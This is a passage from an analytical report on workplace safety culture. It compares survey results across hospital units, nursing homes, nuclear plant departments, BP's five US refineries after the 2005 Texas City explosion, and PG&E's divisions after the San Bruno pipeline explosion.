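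Hospital staff in different units differed most in what they thought of their own managers and colleagues, and hardly at all in whether they thought tiredness affected their work. Similarly, the American nuclear sites differed most in how committed to safety staff thought management was, and least in whether staff accepted personal responsibility for safety. This suggests that local leadership explains more of the difference between units than people's beliefs about their own duties do. But the questions themselves produce part of the pattern. Staff on each ward were judging a different manager, whereas tiredness is much the same everywhere. And nearly everyone at the American sites accepted personal responsibility, with an average score of 6.5 out of 7, so the sites had little room to differ.

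Deilkås and Hofoss also tested whether their model needed the department level. Leaving it out made the fit significantly worse for safety climate, job satisfaction and working conditions, but not for the other four subjects. With only ten departments, the test could easily have missed moderate differences. For safety climate, they still estimated more variation between wards than between departments. This counts somewhat against hazard as the main explanation, since wards in the same department tend to have more similar work than wards in different departments. But the comparison is imperfect, because a department's outpatient clinic and bed ward can have quite different hazards.

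The nursing homes of Tønsberg, a Norwegian town, allow a closer comparison because they all care for frail old people and Norway standardises the service. *Opportunities for improvement in nursing homes* (Deilkås, Hofoss and colleagues, 2019) draws on answers from 288 employees in 34 wards across all five homes. Differences between homes accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in any score. Differences between wards accounted for 12 per cent of the variation in safety climate, 13 per cent in working conditions and 14 per cent in perceptions of management.

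Wards accounted for only 3 per cent of the variation in teamwork in the nursing homes, whereas wards and departments accounted for 19 per cent at Akershus, a hospital with operating theatres and laboratories. We would expect such a difference if hazard were the main reason why units differ. But for safety climate and working conditions, units accounted for nearly as much variation in the nursing homes as in the hospital, so something other than the type of patient must have made the nursing-home wards differ.

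The differences in safety climate between wards were probably due partly to who worked there, since they disappeared when Deilkås and colleagues allowed for employees' gender, age, experience and mother tongue. The differences in working conditions and perceptions of management remained and even grew. The wards were also small, with eight or nine respondents on average, so their safety climate averages had a reliability of only about 0.53. The true share of variation in safety climate that lay between wards could plausibly have been anywhere from 1 to 24 per cent. The nursing homes are therefore better evidence that working conditions differ between similar wards than that safety climate does.

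Much larger surveys also find variation at several levels. Sorra and Dyer (2010), in *Multilevel psychometric properties of the AHRQ hospital survey on patient safety culture*, confirmed that responses from 50,513 staff in 2,267 units of 331 American hospitals varied between individuals, units and hospitals. In 18 Japanese hospitals, Fujita, Seto and colleagues (2014), in *Characteristics of unit-level patient safety culture in hospitals in Japan*, grouped units by their pattern of scores on 12 topics so that managers could look for problems common to each group.

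### Departments in nuclear plants

Researchers can compare the same departments across several nuclear plants, which all have the same main hazard. *Professional subcultures in nuclear power plants* (Rollenhagen, Westerlund and Näswall, 2013) compared operation, maintenance and engineering support, the three largest departments, at three Swedish plants. It covered six subjects: safety management, learning from change and experience, the immediate working group, knowledge and participation, occupational safety, and resources. Both plants and departments differed on several subjects, but the differences between departments were larger overall.

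With three departments at each of three plants, researchers can separate the effect of the department from that of the plant. If maintenance scored ten points below operation at all three plants, the cause would probably be something about maintenance work or the people who do it. If maintenance scored lower at only one plant, a local manager or budget would be a more likely cause. The larger differences between departments in Sweden therefore suggest that what people did mattered more than which plant employed them.

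This result favours the structural explanation but does not show that hazard was the structural factor responsible. Operators, maintenance workers and engineers at a plant all work beside the same reactor. The hazards of their tasks differ, but so do their training, their working hours and how soon they see the results of a mistake. Schein's theory of occupational cultures would predict a difference between operators and engineers even if their tasks were equally dangerous.

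Badia, Navajas and Losilla (2020), in *Organizational Culture and Subcultures in the Spanish Nuclear Industry*, analysed answers from a much larger sample of 5,794 people at four nuclear power plants and three public companies that handle waste, make fuel or make components. The questionnaire covered the behaviour that colleagues expected of one another. A "constructive" culture encourages cooperation and achievement. A "passive/defensive" culture encourages people to please their superiors and wait for others to act, and an "aggressive/defensive" culture encourages them to compete and oppose new ideas.

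Badia and colleagues report effect sizes, which are the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individuals. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. An effect size of d accounts for at most d² ÷ (d² + 4) of the total variation, and exactly that much when the two groups are the same size. The table uses this formula so that the Spanish results can be compared with the intraclass correlations above.

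| Comparison of constructive culture, scored from 1 to 5 | Averages | Effect size | Largest share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power plants and public companies | 3.55 and 3.18 | 0.54 | 7% |
| Facilities and headquarters, all organisations | 3.52 and 3.34 | 0.26 | 2% |
| Facilities and headquarters, public companies only | 3.28 and 3.03 | 0.36 | 3% |
| Contractors and own staff, one public company | 3.53 and 3.13 | 0.57 | 8% |

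The power plants were very similar to one another. On constructive culture, only one pair of plants differed by even a small effect size, 0.24. The structural explanation predicts this similarity, because the plants share the same hazard. It also fits the difference between the plants and the public companies, because a reactor is more dangerous than a component factory. But the plants were privately owned, so ownership could also explain that difference, and Badia and colleagues mention both possibilities. The organisations also answered the surveys at different times between 2007 and 2019, some perhaps before the 2011 Fukushima accident and others after it.

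Badia and colleagues had no data on departments, but in one company they could compare people who operated and maintained the facility with specialists who designed its procedures and standards. The two groups had similar scores for constructive culture. The operating and maintenance staff scored higher on passive/defensive culture (effect size 0.31) and aggressive/defensive culture (effect size 0.24). They also scored higher on the individual habits of avoiding blame, seeking approval and perfectionism.

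These scores are good evidence that groups with different tasks have different cultures, but weak evidence about which group manages risk better. The questionnaire classes defensive habits as undesirable, but a nuclear operator who follows the rules and pays close attention to detail may be doing what the job requires. Badia and colleagues ask whether nuclear technology makes some of these habits necessary.

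### Rank and profession

Departments also contain people of different ranks, who often disagree about safety. In *An examination of different safety cultures in a nuclear processing plant*, Harvey, Erdos and colleagues (2002) gave a 60-item questionnaire to staff of four departments. They found differences between departments but also large differences between grades of employee, and concluded that the plant had at least two safety cultures.

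*An analysis of safety culture attitudes in a highly regulated environment* reports on a 60-item questionnaire given to 1,550 employees at two British nuclear plants, with an average response rate of 64.7 per cent. Shop-floor workers and managers at both plants thought about safety under the same six headings, including risk-taking, complacency and management style. However, a discriminant analysis, which looks for the combination of answers that best separates groups, could distinguish three groups of employees. Employees may therefore agree about which subjects belong to safety but disagree about how well their plant deals with them.

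Two departments can have different average scores without having different cultures, if one employs a larger share of managers. Suppose that managers give safety 80 points and shop-floor workers give it 60, whichever department they work in. A department where 40 per cent of the staff are managers will average 68, and one where 10 per cent are managers will average 62. That six-point gap is as large as the standard deviation between units at Akershus.

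Comparing people of the same rank and profession is the obvious remedy, but it can remove a real cause of the differences between units as well as a false one. An operating theatre employs surgeons and anaesthetists because of the work it does, so if their training shapes its culture, the work has shaped the culture too. A comparison between nurses alone would miss that. It is probably best to give figures with and without adjustment for rank and profession, as Deilkås and colleagues did in the nursing homes, since comparing them shows how much of the gap between units depends on who works in each.

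In hospitals, attitudes to safety differ by profession even within one branch of medicine. *Patient safety in surgical environments*, a Norwegian survey, found that scores differed significantly between five professional groups, and that most also differed between surgical departments. In *Patient safety culture in resource-limited healthcare settings*, the survey of Ethiopian hospitals, the odds that a midwife gave a higher rating of patient safety were about a fifth of those for a mixed group of clinical team leaders and other staff, after adjusting for the type of unit they worked in.

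A single department can contain several subcultures. *Measuring maintenance culture and maintenance core task with CULTURE-questionnaire* reports a survey of a nuclear power plant's maintenance organisation that found several partly overlapping subcultures. People's position in the hierarchy influenced what they thought the organisation valued, and their feelings about it depended on how they approached maintenance work.

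Offshore oil and gas workers share an employer and often a platform, which they cannot leave at the end of a shift. Mearns et al. received questionnaires from 722 workers on ten British installations. Most felt safe and were satisfied with safety measures, but their attitudes to safety varied with seniority, occupation, age, shift and whether they had been in an accident. The survey gives some support to both the structural explanation, which covers occupation, and the contingent one, which covers past accidents. Only 33 per cent of workers replied, and the others may have held different views.

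Researchers disagree about whether subcultures make an organisation less safe. Rollenhagen and colleagues worry that people from different professions find it harder to cooperate. Mearns and colleagues suggest that a strong, uniform culture can lead to complacency, and Badia and colleagues point out that one group may know about a warning sign everyone else has missed. Both arguments are plausible. Members of a subculture can help prevent an accident by noticing something others do not, but only if the others listen to them.

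### Whether greater hazard makes units more careful

In the Ethiopian survey, intensive care scored lower than units with less sick patients. It should have scored higher if a greater hazard made staff more careful and surveys recorded that care. Researchers questioned 582 staff at five public hospitals in 2024, including 128 who worked in intensive care. On nine of the ten subjects, intensive care scored significantly below the emergency and outpatient departments, which the researchers treated as one group. The largest gap was 0.8 of a point on a five-point scale, between intensive care and medical wards on learning and continuous improvement.

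The results show no clear split between dangerous units with low scores and safe units with high scores. Surgical wards scored significantly lower than medical wards on two subjects and did not differ significantly from intensive care. Emergency work is also dangerous, but the researchers grouped emergency staff with outpatient staff, and the combined group had some of the higher scores. It is therefore unclear whether emergency staff were unusually positive or outpatient staff raised the average.

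The researchers attribute the low scores to poor support from managers, missing equipment, heavy workloads, and shortages of staff and training. A hospital could fix these problems, for example by buying monitors and hiring nurses, without changing the purpose of intensive care. But the hazards of intensive care probably make their effects worse. A medical ward can often manage for a day without a working monitor, while in an intensive care unit with the same shortage a patient may die. Intensive care may therefore have been the worst affected even if all wards were equally short of resources.

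The survey is a poor test of the workload explanation. Its four questions on staffing and pace of work had an internal consistency of 0.19, far below the usual minimum of 0.70, so they did not reliably measure any single thing. This was the only subject on which the units did not differ significantly, but with such poor measurement the survey could have missed even a large difference in workload.

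After the researchers allowed for profession, experience and scores on all ten subjects, intensive care staff were not significantly less likely than emergency and outpatient staff to give a good overall rating of patient safety (odds ratio 0.70, plausible range 0.40 to 1.24). This result may understate the difference between the units. If poor communication is one way a unit becomes unsafe, allowing for communication scores removes part of the difference the researchers were looking for.

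A unit may also score low because it falls further short of what it needs, even if it takes more precautions than any other unit. One survey question asked whether the unit had enough staff for its workload. Staff in an intensive care unit with one nurse for every three patients might reasonably answer no, while staff on a medical ward with one for every ten might answer yes. In the previous section's model, the scores would then reflect how far a unit's precaution falls below the ideal amount, x*, rather than the precaution itself.

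The Ethiopian result therefore counts against the claim that greater hazard produces higher safety scores, but it does not show whether greater hazard leads people to take more precautions. Finding that out would require observing what staff do, such as how often they check a drug dose before giving it. The researchers cite earlier studies in Iran and Tunisia in which intensive care also scored low, so the result is probably not peculiar to these five hospitals.

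Comparing industries is another way to test the hazard explanation. Researchers used two safety questionnaires to study a group of employees from each of the nuclear, chemical and manufacturing industries. Nuclear and manufacturing staff answered very similar questions, and their answers fell under similar headings despite the difference in hazard. But their scores varied greatly by company and employee grade. The researchers concluded that rank and how prominent safety was in the company explained the differences better than the choice of questionnaire did.

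The effect of rank is a problem for a simple hazard explanation, because managers and shop-floor workers in the same dangerous company gave different answers. Differences in personal danger could explain this for injuries, since a fitter can lose a hand in a machine that a manager never works with. That explanation is less convincing for an explosion or a release of radiation that would harm people throughout the site.

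The salience of safety does not clearly favour either a structural or a contingent explanation. Safety may be prominent in a nuclear company because a reactor is dangerous, which is structural, or because a regulator has just fined the company, which is contingent. Researchers cannot separate the two with only one group from each industry.

### What a low score can mean

Two wards may get the same score for opposite reasons. In one, staff rarely discuss mistakes and are unaware of most of them. In the other, staff discuss mistakes every week and are critical of their unit because they know how many there have been. A manager who relied on the score would give both wards the same training. Surveying more staff makes the average more precise, but if people on one ward are more candid, it does not remove the effect of their candour on the score.

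Reports of mistakes are also a poor guide on their own, because staff may not report everything. In the Ethiopian hospitals, 56 per cent of respondents had reported no patient safety incidents in the previous 12 months. Of the 60 people who added comments, 17 complained that there was no reporting system and 12 mentioned poor support from managers and a culture of blame. Some units probably had few reports because people had no way to make them or feared the consequences.

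The way researchers collect answers can also affect candour. At Akershus, 98 per cent of staff who received the questionnaire at a staff meeting completed it, which greatly reduces the risk that only the most or least satisfied replied. The forms were anonymous, but staff filled them in among their colleagues, which may have made some of them more guarded. Researchers who send the form home may get franker answers, but from fewer people.

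Questionnaires also cover only what their designers thought to ask. In *Digging deeper!*, Schöbel, Klostermann and colleagues (2017) argue that questionnaires can miss dangers that nobody in the plant considers important. This is a serious weakness if normalisation of deviance is common. For example, the space shuttle engineers who had come to accept damaged seals might well have agreed on a questionnaire that their programme put safety first.

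Schöbel and colleagues developed a method that looks for contradictions between what people say and what they do. At a German nuclear plant, they asked 24 middle managers how far the plant followed 64 working practices, such as reporting safety deficiencies, and then compared these practices with the values that people at the plant professed. If managers stress the importance of rules but tolerate violations, for example, researchers can ask what people really assume about rules. They repeated the method at a second plant and concluded from both that it could uncover assumptions relevant to safety. The method depends partly on managers' opinions, which is a drawback when rank affects answers so much. It would also take far longer than a questionnaire to apply to 45 hospital units.

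Even an accurate score would not show what caused a unit's culture. A ward may score low because its manager arrived last month, because the hospital cut its staff last year or because it has had the same habits for twenty years.

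## BP's five US refineries: the same activity, different cultures

BP's five US refineries had very different cultures, although their basic work was the same. In 2006, 49 per cent of operators at Toledo, Ohio, thought that operational pressures led people to cut corners on process safety, compared with 11 per cent at Cherry Point, Washington. The other three were at Texas City, Texas; Whiting, Indiana; and Carson, California. The five had different former owners, plant managers and spending histories, so comparing them gives some idea of what, other than hazard, might explain the gap.

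### The explosion at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at Texas City were restarting a unit that makes a high-octane component of petrol when they accidentally overfilled a distillation tower and its attached drum with flammable liquid. Alarms and gauges that could have warned them were not in working order, according to a Department of Energy safety advisory (2007). The drum vented straight into the air, and the escaping vapour exploded. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, reported in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) that 15 people died and 180 were injured. All the dead had been in or near temporary work trailers, some only 121 feet from the drum.

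The drum had released flammable vapour in four other serious incidents since 1995, but the vapour never caught fire. Amoco, the American oil company that owned the refinery until 1998, had replaced the drum with an identical one in 1997. Amoco's own standards recommended connecting it to a flare, which burns off escaping gas, but nobody did. As with the space shuttle's damaged seals, the earlier incidents gave repeated warnings without causing harm.

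The U.S. Chemical Safety Board urged BP to appoint an independent panel to examine its safety oversight, including how it managed refineries acquired through mergers. The panel, chaired by former US Secretary of State James Baker, concluded in *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007) that BP had no common, unifying process safety culture across the five sites. Under its terms of reference, the panel was not to assign blame or look for the root causes of the explosion, so its report describes the differences between the refineries more fully than it explains them.

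### Why BP's falling injury rate was misleading

A personal safety hazard, such as an unguarded machine, is usually close to the person it might injure, and that person can often avoid it. Process safety depends on many separate controls, such as pressure valves, alarms, inspections and operating procedures, and a worker may be unable to tell when one has failed.

American companies report injuries per 200,000 hours worked, which is about a year's work for 100 people. Texas City normally had about 1,800 employees and 2,000 contractors, so a rate of 1 would mean about 38 injuries a year. If neglected maintenance raised the yearly chance of an explosion from 1 in 100 to 1 in 50, there would still be no explosion and about 38 injuries in nearly every year, so the injury rate would not reflect the higher risk.

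BP's injury rates were better than the industry average and still improving, and its executives took this as a sign that process safety was acceptable too. Baker and colleagues call this a "false sense of confidence". BP had reasons to concentrate on injuries, since regulators required the figures and other companies published theirs. Driving was also the largest cause of death in its workforce, accounting for 70 per cent of employee and contractor deaths in 2003. But BP had no comparable measures or targets for process safety.

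Bonuses reinforced BP's mistake of measuring safety mainly by injuries. Typically, 30 per cent of a refinery's bonus scheme depended on safety. A plant manager's target bonus was 40 per cent of salary, so about 12 per cent of salary could depend on these measures. Such a scheme gives people a reason not to report injuries. Some refineries also paid bonuses for finishing maintenance shutdowns on schedule, which may have encouraged people to take risks with the process.

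Senior executives also had difficulty seeing differences between sites. The safety information formally reported to the head of BP's refining and marketing business combined the figures for individual refineries into an average, which can hide a weak site. Those figures also mostly measured something other than the risk of a major accident.

### What workers at each refinery said

The panel wrote its own questionnaire because it could not find a suitable one about process safety. Over two weeks in May 2006, employees and contractors anonymously gave their opinions on 65 statements about reporting, training, supervision and similar subjects. Of 10,298 people, 7,451 (72 per cent) replied. The response rate was 76 per cent at Texas City, 74 per cent at Cherry Point, 71 per cent at Toledo, 67 per cent at Carson and 65 per cent at Whiting.

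For eight of the statements, the table gives the percentage of operators who answered unfavourably. The last row gives the simple average of each column.

| Unfavourable opinion | Cherry Point | Carson | Whiting | Texas City | Toledo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers do not show by their actions that process safety is a high priority | 12 | 17 | 16 | 29 | 54 |
| Operational pressures lead people to cut corners | 11 | 19 | 28 | 35 | 49 |
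| Short-term financial goals compromise process safety | 15 | 15 | 24 | 30 | 45 |
| Production comes before process safety in my work group | 13 | 21 | 20 | 33 | 42 |
| The culture does not encourage people to raise concerns | 1 | 8 | 9 | 23 | 30 |
| After an incident, managers do not put correcting hazards before blame | 7 | 16 | 25 | 46 | 50 |
| I cannot challenge my supervisor without fear | 9 | 12 | 17 | 28 | 25 |
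| I cannot challenge refinery managers without fear | 14 | 21 | 16 | 43 | 52 |
| Average | 10 | 16 | 19 | 33 | 43 |

Baker and colleagues thought BP's managers should pay particular attention wherever more than 25 per cent of answers were unfavourable. Operators' answers passed that level on seven of the eight statements at Toledo and Texas City, on one at Whiting, and on none at Carson and Cherry Point.

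The panel and its staff also interviewed more than 700 people at the refineries and in BP's offices. At Toledo, senior managers said that production did not override process safety, but many junior managers doubted this and hourly workers widely believed that it did. Many hourly workers at Texas City said that profit came before safety. People at Whiting described a "can do" culture in which they were proud of keeping the refinery running whatever it took. At Carson, opinions about production pressure varied across the refinery, and few people at Cherry Point thought it was a problem.

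From this evidence, the panel concluded that Cherry Point had a very open and trusting environment and Carson a generally open one, while BP had not established one at Texas City, Toledo or Whiting. It thought the culture was improving at Texas City and Whiting. The panel relied heavily on the interviews when it grouped Whiting with Texas City and Toledo. In those interviews, some workers said that people who raised concerns were branded as troublemakers. Whiting's operators answered the survey much more like Carson's than Texas City's.

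The panel also had to choose its interviewees from lists, which BP and the United Steelworkers union compiled jointly at four refineries. BP alone compiled the list at Cherry Point, where the employees had no union. This could have made Cherry Point look better in the interviews, but it cannot explain the survey results, because everyone could take part in the survey.

The explosion may have affected people's answers at Texas City, since the survey took place 14 months later. But an internal audit had already criticised the refinery's "blame" culture in 2003. Toledo had no comparable disaster in 2005, yet its operators gave more negative answers than those at Texas City. A consulting firm had reported in 2004 that getting the job done took precedence over safety there. At least some of the problems at both refineries therefore predated the explosion.

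### Differences by job

The averages for other jobs show where the differences between refineries were largest. They use the same eight statements.

| Group | Cherry Point | Carson | Whiting | Texas City | Toledo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 10 | 16 | 19 | 33 | 43 |
| Maintenance technicians | 16 | 26 | 21 | 35 | 47 |
| Engineers | 6 | 10 | 9 | 18 | 20 |
| Operations managers | 7 | 6 | 7 | 11 | 13 |
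| Contractors | 21 | 19 | 22 | 22 | 25 |

Toledo and Texas City had the worst results in every job group, so the mix of jobs at each site does not fully explain the difference. But answers varied with rank far more at some refineries than at others. At Toledo, operators gave unfavourable answers about 30 percentage points more often than operations managers did, compared with about four points at Cherry Point. A senior executive who spoke only to the managers would have thought the two refineries fairly similar.

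Contractors gave similar answers at every refinery. They worked around the same equipment as BP's own staff, so if the state of the plant had caused the differences among operators, contractors' answers should have varied too. This suggests that the differences had more to do with how each refinery's managers dealt with BP's own employees. However, the evidence is only suggestive, because contractors may know less about the process and may judge a refinery against other companies' sites where they have worked.

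### What else differed between the refineries

The next table compares the refineries' histories and sizes.

| | Cherry Point | Carson | Whiting | Texas City | Toledo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former owner | ARCO | ARCO | Amoco | Amoco | Sohio |
| Year BP took control | 2000 | 2000 | 1998 | 1998 | 1987 |
| First operated or built | 1971 | Late 1930s | 1890 | 1934 | 1919 |
| Capacity, barrels a day | 244,000 | 280,000 | 400,000 | 470,000 | 150,000 |
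| Plant managers, 1997 to late 2006 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Union for hourly employees | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

#### Former owners

The two refineries with the most open cultures had both belonged to ARCO, another American oil company. Baker and colleagues understood that these cultures largely dated from before BP bought ARCO in 2000. If so, BP inherited them, and they survived six years under its ownership. One possible reason is that ARCO made Carson's plant manager responsible for operations but not for financial performance. BP made its plant managers responsible for both, so they had to weigh precaution against profit themselves.

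An inherited safety culture can also begin with one person. Many people credited Mike Hoffman, whom ARCO made Carson's manager in 1998, with dramatically improving the refinery's safety culture. BP put him in charge of refining worldwide in 2002, but in 2006 Texas City and Toledo still had much worse survey results than Carson. A good manager may therefore be able to change one site but not spread that change from head office.

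Former ownership does not explain the rest of the ranking nearly as well. Whiting and Texas City had both belonged to Amoco, yet operators at Texas City gave far more unfavourable answers. Whiting's maintenance technicians even answered more favourably than Carson's. Sohio's influence at Toledo is less plausible, because BP had controlled that refinery for 19 years by the time of the survey.

Another possible explanation is that BP weakened good cultures gradually and had had less time to do so at Cherry Point and Carson. Among operators, results were best at the refineries it had owned for the shortest time and worst at the one it had owned longest. But many workers at Whiting said they felt much more comfortable reporting safety problems than they had before Amoco merged with BP, which is some evidence against a steady decline there.

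#### Local autonomy

BP gave plant managers wide freedom to run their refineries. Head office issued minimum requirements for hazardous processes, but each plant manager largely decided how quickly to introduce them. For years the refineries also used engineering standards inherited from their former owners. This autonomy helps to explain how such different cultures could last within one company, though it cannot explain why Toledo did worse than Cherry Point, because BP applied the same policy to both.

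Communication between sites was also poor. Workers at every refinery except Cherry Point said they often heard nothing about incidents elsewhere in their own refinery, let alone at the others. Good practice at one site was therefore unlikely to spread by itself.

#### Changes of manager

The number of plant managers at each refinery roughly matches the survey results, with Cherry Point having had the fewest and Texas City the most. The panel thought frequent changes of manager had damaged safety leadership. Workers at Toledo said each new manager had different priorities and BP seemed to treat the refinery as a training ground. The panel also argued that changing managers matters most where a refinery's culture or management systems are already weak, because safety then depends more on individuals.

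But manager turnover cannot fully explain the differences. Toledo and Whiting both had five managers over the period, yet Toledo's operators gave more than twice as many unfavourable answers as Whiting's. Poor performance may also cause turnover, since a company is more likely to replace the manager of a refinery that is doing badly. The panel attributed the turnover at Texas City mainly to BP's difficulty in deciding how to manage the refinery together with its nearby chemical operations.

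#### Budgets

Spending at Texas City fell sharply under both owners. Maintenance spending fell by 41 per cent between 1992 and 1999, mostly under Amoco, and capital spending fell by 84 per cent between 1992 and 2000. After taking over, BP challenged its refineries to cut their budgets by another 25 per cent. Consultants BP hired in 2002 linked the cuts to the refinery's declining reliability. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) blamed the explosion on failings at all levels of BP. According to Process Engineering's *Cost cutting BP bosses blamed for Texas City disaster* (2007), the Board found that executives had made major spending cuts without assessing their effect on safety at the refinery.

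This is good evidence that cost pressure mattered at Texas City, as Rasmussen's account of drift would predict, but it is less useful for explaining the differences between refineries. Many workers at Toledo believed that BP had slashed their maintenance budget, but company documents indicate that it had risen since 2002. Whiting acknowledged in its 2005 business plan that low spending had left it with decaying equipment and safety problems, yet its survey results were much better than Toledo's.

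Budgets may still have contributed in ways the panel could not measure. It did not see detailed budget requests for each refinery, and BP did not record safety spending separately. The panel therefore could not tell whether head office had refused money for safety or plant managers had stopped asking for it. John Browne, BP's chief executive, told staff in 2006 that people who make do without something for long enough stop noticing they lack it. If that happened, a budget cut could keep affecting a refinery's culture after spending had recovered, much as production pressure did in the shuttle programme.

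#### Relations with the workforce

Cherry Point was the only refinery where hourly workers had no union. But the same union represented most hourly workers at both Carson and Toledo, so union representation does not explain why Carson did so much better. Staffing matches the differences in culture somewhat better. Cherry Point's workers generally had no complaints about it, while nearly a third of Toledo's operators said they sometimes had too few people to work safely. But Carson's operators were more worried about staffing than Cherry Point's, even though Carson had a generally open culture.

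Trust between managers and workers correlates very closely with the survey results, but only because many of the survey questions were about trust. An explanation would have to show why workers at Toledo trusted their managers less than workers at Carson did.

### Whether the refineries' hazards explain the differences

All five refineries processed large amounts of flammable material, but their hazards differed. Texas City was BP's largest refinery worldwide and had four chemical units, while Cherry Point was newer and simpler. If greater size or complexity produced a worse culture, these differences could explain why Texas City did worse than Cherry Point.

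Toledo is strong evidence against size as the main cause, because it was the smallest refinery and had the worst results. Complexity is no better an explanation for Carson's results. Carson had at least 28 major processing units, compared with 33 refining and chemical units at Texas City and 12 main units at Cherry Point, yet its operators' answers were much closer to Cherry Point's than to Texas City's.

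Age fits the ranking a little better, since the two newest refineries had the best results among operators. But Carson was only a few years newer than Texas City, and Whiting was the oldest. A refinery's opening date is also a poor measure of hazard, because owners had rebuilt and expanded parts of these sites many times. A researcher would need to know the condition of the equipment at each one to rule out hazard as a cause of the differences.

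Hazard may explain the refineries' similarities better than their differences. At every site, including Cherry Point, Baker and colleagues found examples of poor operating discipline, tolerance of serious departures from safe practice and apparent complacency about serious process risks. Refinery explosions are rare enough that people can work for years without seeing one, which could make complacency likely at any refinery.

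One case at Whiting shows how a serious warning could become routine. Some of the refinery's pressure relief valves had a thin disk in front of them, designed to burst if the pressure rose too high. If pressure builds up between the disk and the valve, the disk needs a higher pressure to burst, so the valve may open too late. The panel's consultants found this problem on a distillation tower in March 2006. Operators had been recording it in quarterly logs for two years, and every log showed too much pressure behind seven of the eight disks. BP corrected the problem quickly once the consultants pointed it out.

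The weaknesses the refineries shared could also have come from their owner, BP, which had set no proper process safety targets at any of its refineries. Separating the two explanations would require the same survey at other companies' refineries. The panel had no such results and said it could not judge whether BP was better or worse than its competitors.

### How much five refineries can prove

With only five refineries, a false explanation can easily seem to fit. There are ten ways to choose two refineries from five, so if operators' results had nothing to do with former ownership, the two ARCO refineries would still have a 1 in 10 chance of taking the top two places. Anyone who tests several explanations is even more likely to find one that fits by luck. With five unrelated explanations, each having a 1 in 10 chance, the probability that at least one would fit is:

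1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

This figure is only a rough guide because the actual explanations are related to one another. The case for inheritance from ARCO rests partly on the ranking and partly on the panel's finding that the good cultures were older than BP's ownership. But the panel gives no survey results from before 2000 that could confirm this, because nobody had used the questionnaire before.

The differences between the refineries are much more certain than any explanation of them. If operators at each refinery replied at the same rate as everyone else there, their answers about cutting corners would not make Cherry Point look worse than Toledo, even under extreme assumptions about those who did not reply. If all the non-respondents at Cherry Point had answered unfavourably and none at Toledo had, the share of operators answering unfavourably would be about 34 per cent at Cherry Point and 35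 per cent at Toledo.

The answers are still opinions, and they do not show how often people at each refinery cut corners. The worst accident also did not happen at Toledo, the refinery with the worst answers. Toledo did have a fatal naphtha release and fire years later, which the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025) discusses alongside Texas City. But BP was running the refinery as a joint venture with Husky, a Canadian oil company, at the time, and people there may have worked quite differently from those who answered the survey in 2006.

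## Pacific Gas and Electric: different hazards under one owner

BP's refineries had different cultures even though they did the same basic work, whereas the divisions of Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the Californian utility, handle different hazards. In 2010 one of PG&E's gas pipes exploded at San Bruno. A review published in 2017 nevertheless put the gas division ahead of the power-line division on safety, and in 2018 a PG&E power line started the deadliest wildfire in California's history. Natural gas was as explosive in 2017 as in 2010, so hazard alone cannot explain how the gas division got ahead. The accident and the attention regulators paid to gas afterwards explain it better.

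### The divisions and their hazards

PG&E supplies about 16 million people across 70,000 square miles of northern and central California. The staff and equipment figures in the table come from NorthStar Consulting Group, which wrote the 2017 review for the state regulator.

| Division | Employees | Main equipment | Main danger to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 5,630 | 6,500 miles of transmission pipe and 42,500 miles of distribution pipe | Explosion |
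| Electricity transmission and distribution | 6,820 | 160,000 miles of line and 2.6 million poles | Wildfire and electrocution |
| Power generation | 783 | 170 dams, 67 hydroelectric powerhouses and three fossil-fuel stations | Dam failure |
| Nuclear | 1,473 | The Diablo Canyon power plant | Release of radiation |

Some mistakes are discovered much sooner than others. A line worker who touches a live wire gets hurt at once, but a bad weld in a pipe or a worn fitting on a pylon can go unnoticed for decades. Gas and electricity crews both work with old equipment that nearly always holds, so either could get used to the danger. However, the damage from a broken power line depends heavily on the weather, because a spark that might do nothing in a wet winter could burn down a town in a dry autumn.

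The nuclear plant also has a different regulator, the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can fine it or shut it down. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) enforces state safety rules for the gas and electricity networks.

### The San Bruno explosion

At about 6.11 p.m. on 9 September 2010, a gas transmission pipe 30 inches wide burst under a road junction in San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco. The burst threw a 28-foot length of pipe about 100 feet, and the escaping gas caught fire. The explosion and fire killed eight people, injured 66 and destroyed 38 homes.

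An independent panel appointed by the CPUC reported in June 2011 that PG&E had a "dysfunctional culture". Senior managers kept a list of the company's major risks and assumed that it guided daily work, but nobody had connected the two. Up to nine levels of management separated the chief executive from front-line staff. Top managers knew and cared most about finance, and they had reorganised the company repeatedly for more than a decade. Responsibility for designing, inspecting and running the gas system was divided among several executives.

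PG&E had received plenty of warning. Its gas pipes had failed in San Francisco in 1981 and in Rancho Cordova in 2008, and several employees had raised concerns about the safety of the gas distribution system at the 2007 shareholders' meeting. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated the explosion, thought PG&E might have prevented it by checking its whole pipeline system after the earlier accidents.

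Gas also seems to have had a low standing in the company. After the explosion, a director said that nobody on the board had experience of gas transmission and distribution. NorthStar mentions a "big E, little G" mentality, in which electricity came first.

This is good evidence that the gas division had a poor safety culture in 2010, but not that the electricity division had a better one. The panel was investigating a gas accident and concentrated on pipelines. Some of the faults it found, such as the layers of management and the emphasis on finance, probably affected every division.

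### How NorthStar compared the divisions

Accidents continued after San Bruno, and in 2014 a house exploded in Carmel. In April 2015 the CPUC fined PG&E $1.6 billion for the San Bruno explosion. That August it opened an investigation into whether the company's culture was to blame for the continuing accidents, and it later brought in NorthStar, a consulting firm, to do the assessment. NorthStar held more than 250 interviews, read the answers to nearly 900 information requests, visited 19 field offices and rode along with the crews who respond to gas leaks and power failures.

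NorthStar ranked the divisions by judgement and did not score them, so nobody can calculate how large the gaps were. It had no first-hand knowledge of PG&E before San Bruno, so it relied on documents and long-serving employees to work out what had changed. It left the nuclear division out of the comparison, except as a source of good practice.

As with hospital departments, the averages hid a lot of variation. NorthStar thought the greatest cultural difference was between head office and the field, where people were in many ways working as they always had. Habits also varied between field offices and between supervisors. Some employees thought substation workers had a better safety culture than most of the company, although substations belong to the electricity division.

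### Differences in the field

Gas and electricity crews often worked from the same service centre, but they had separate managers and used separate parts of the building. Differences between towns or regions are therefore unlikely to explain why the two divisions differed.

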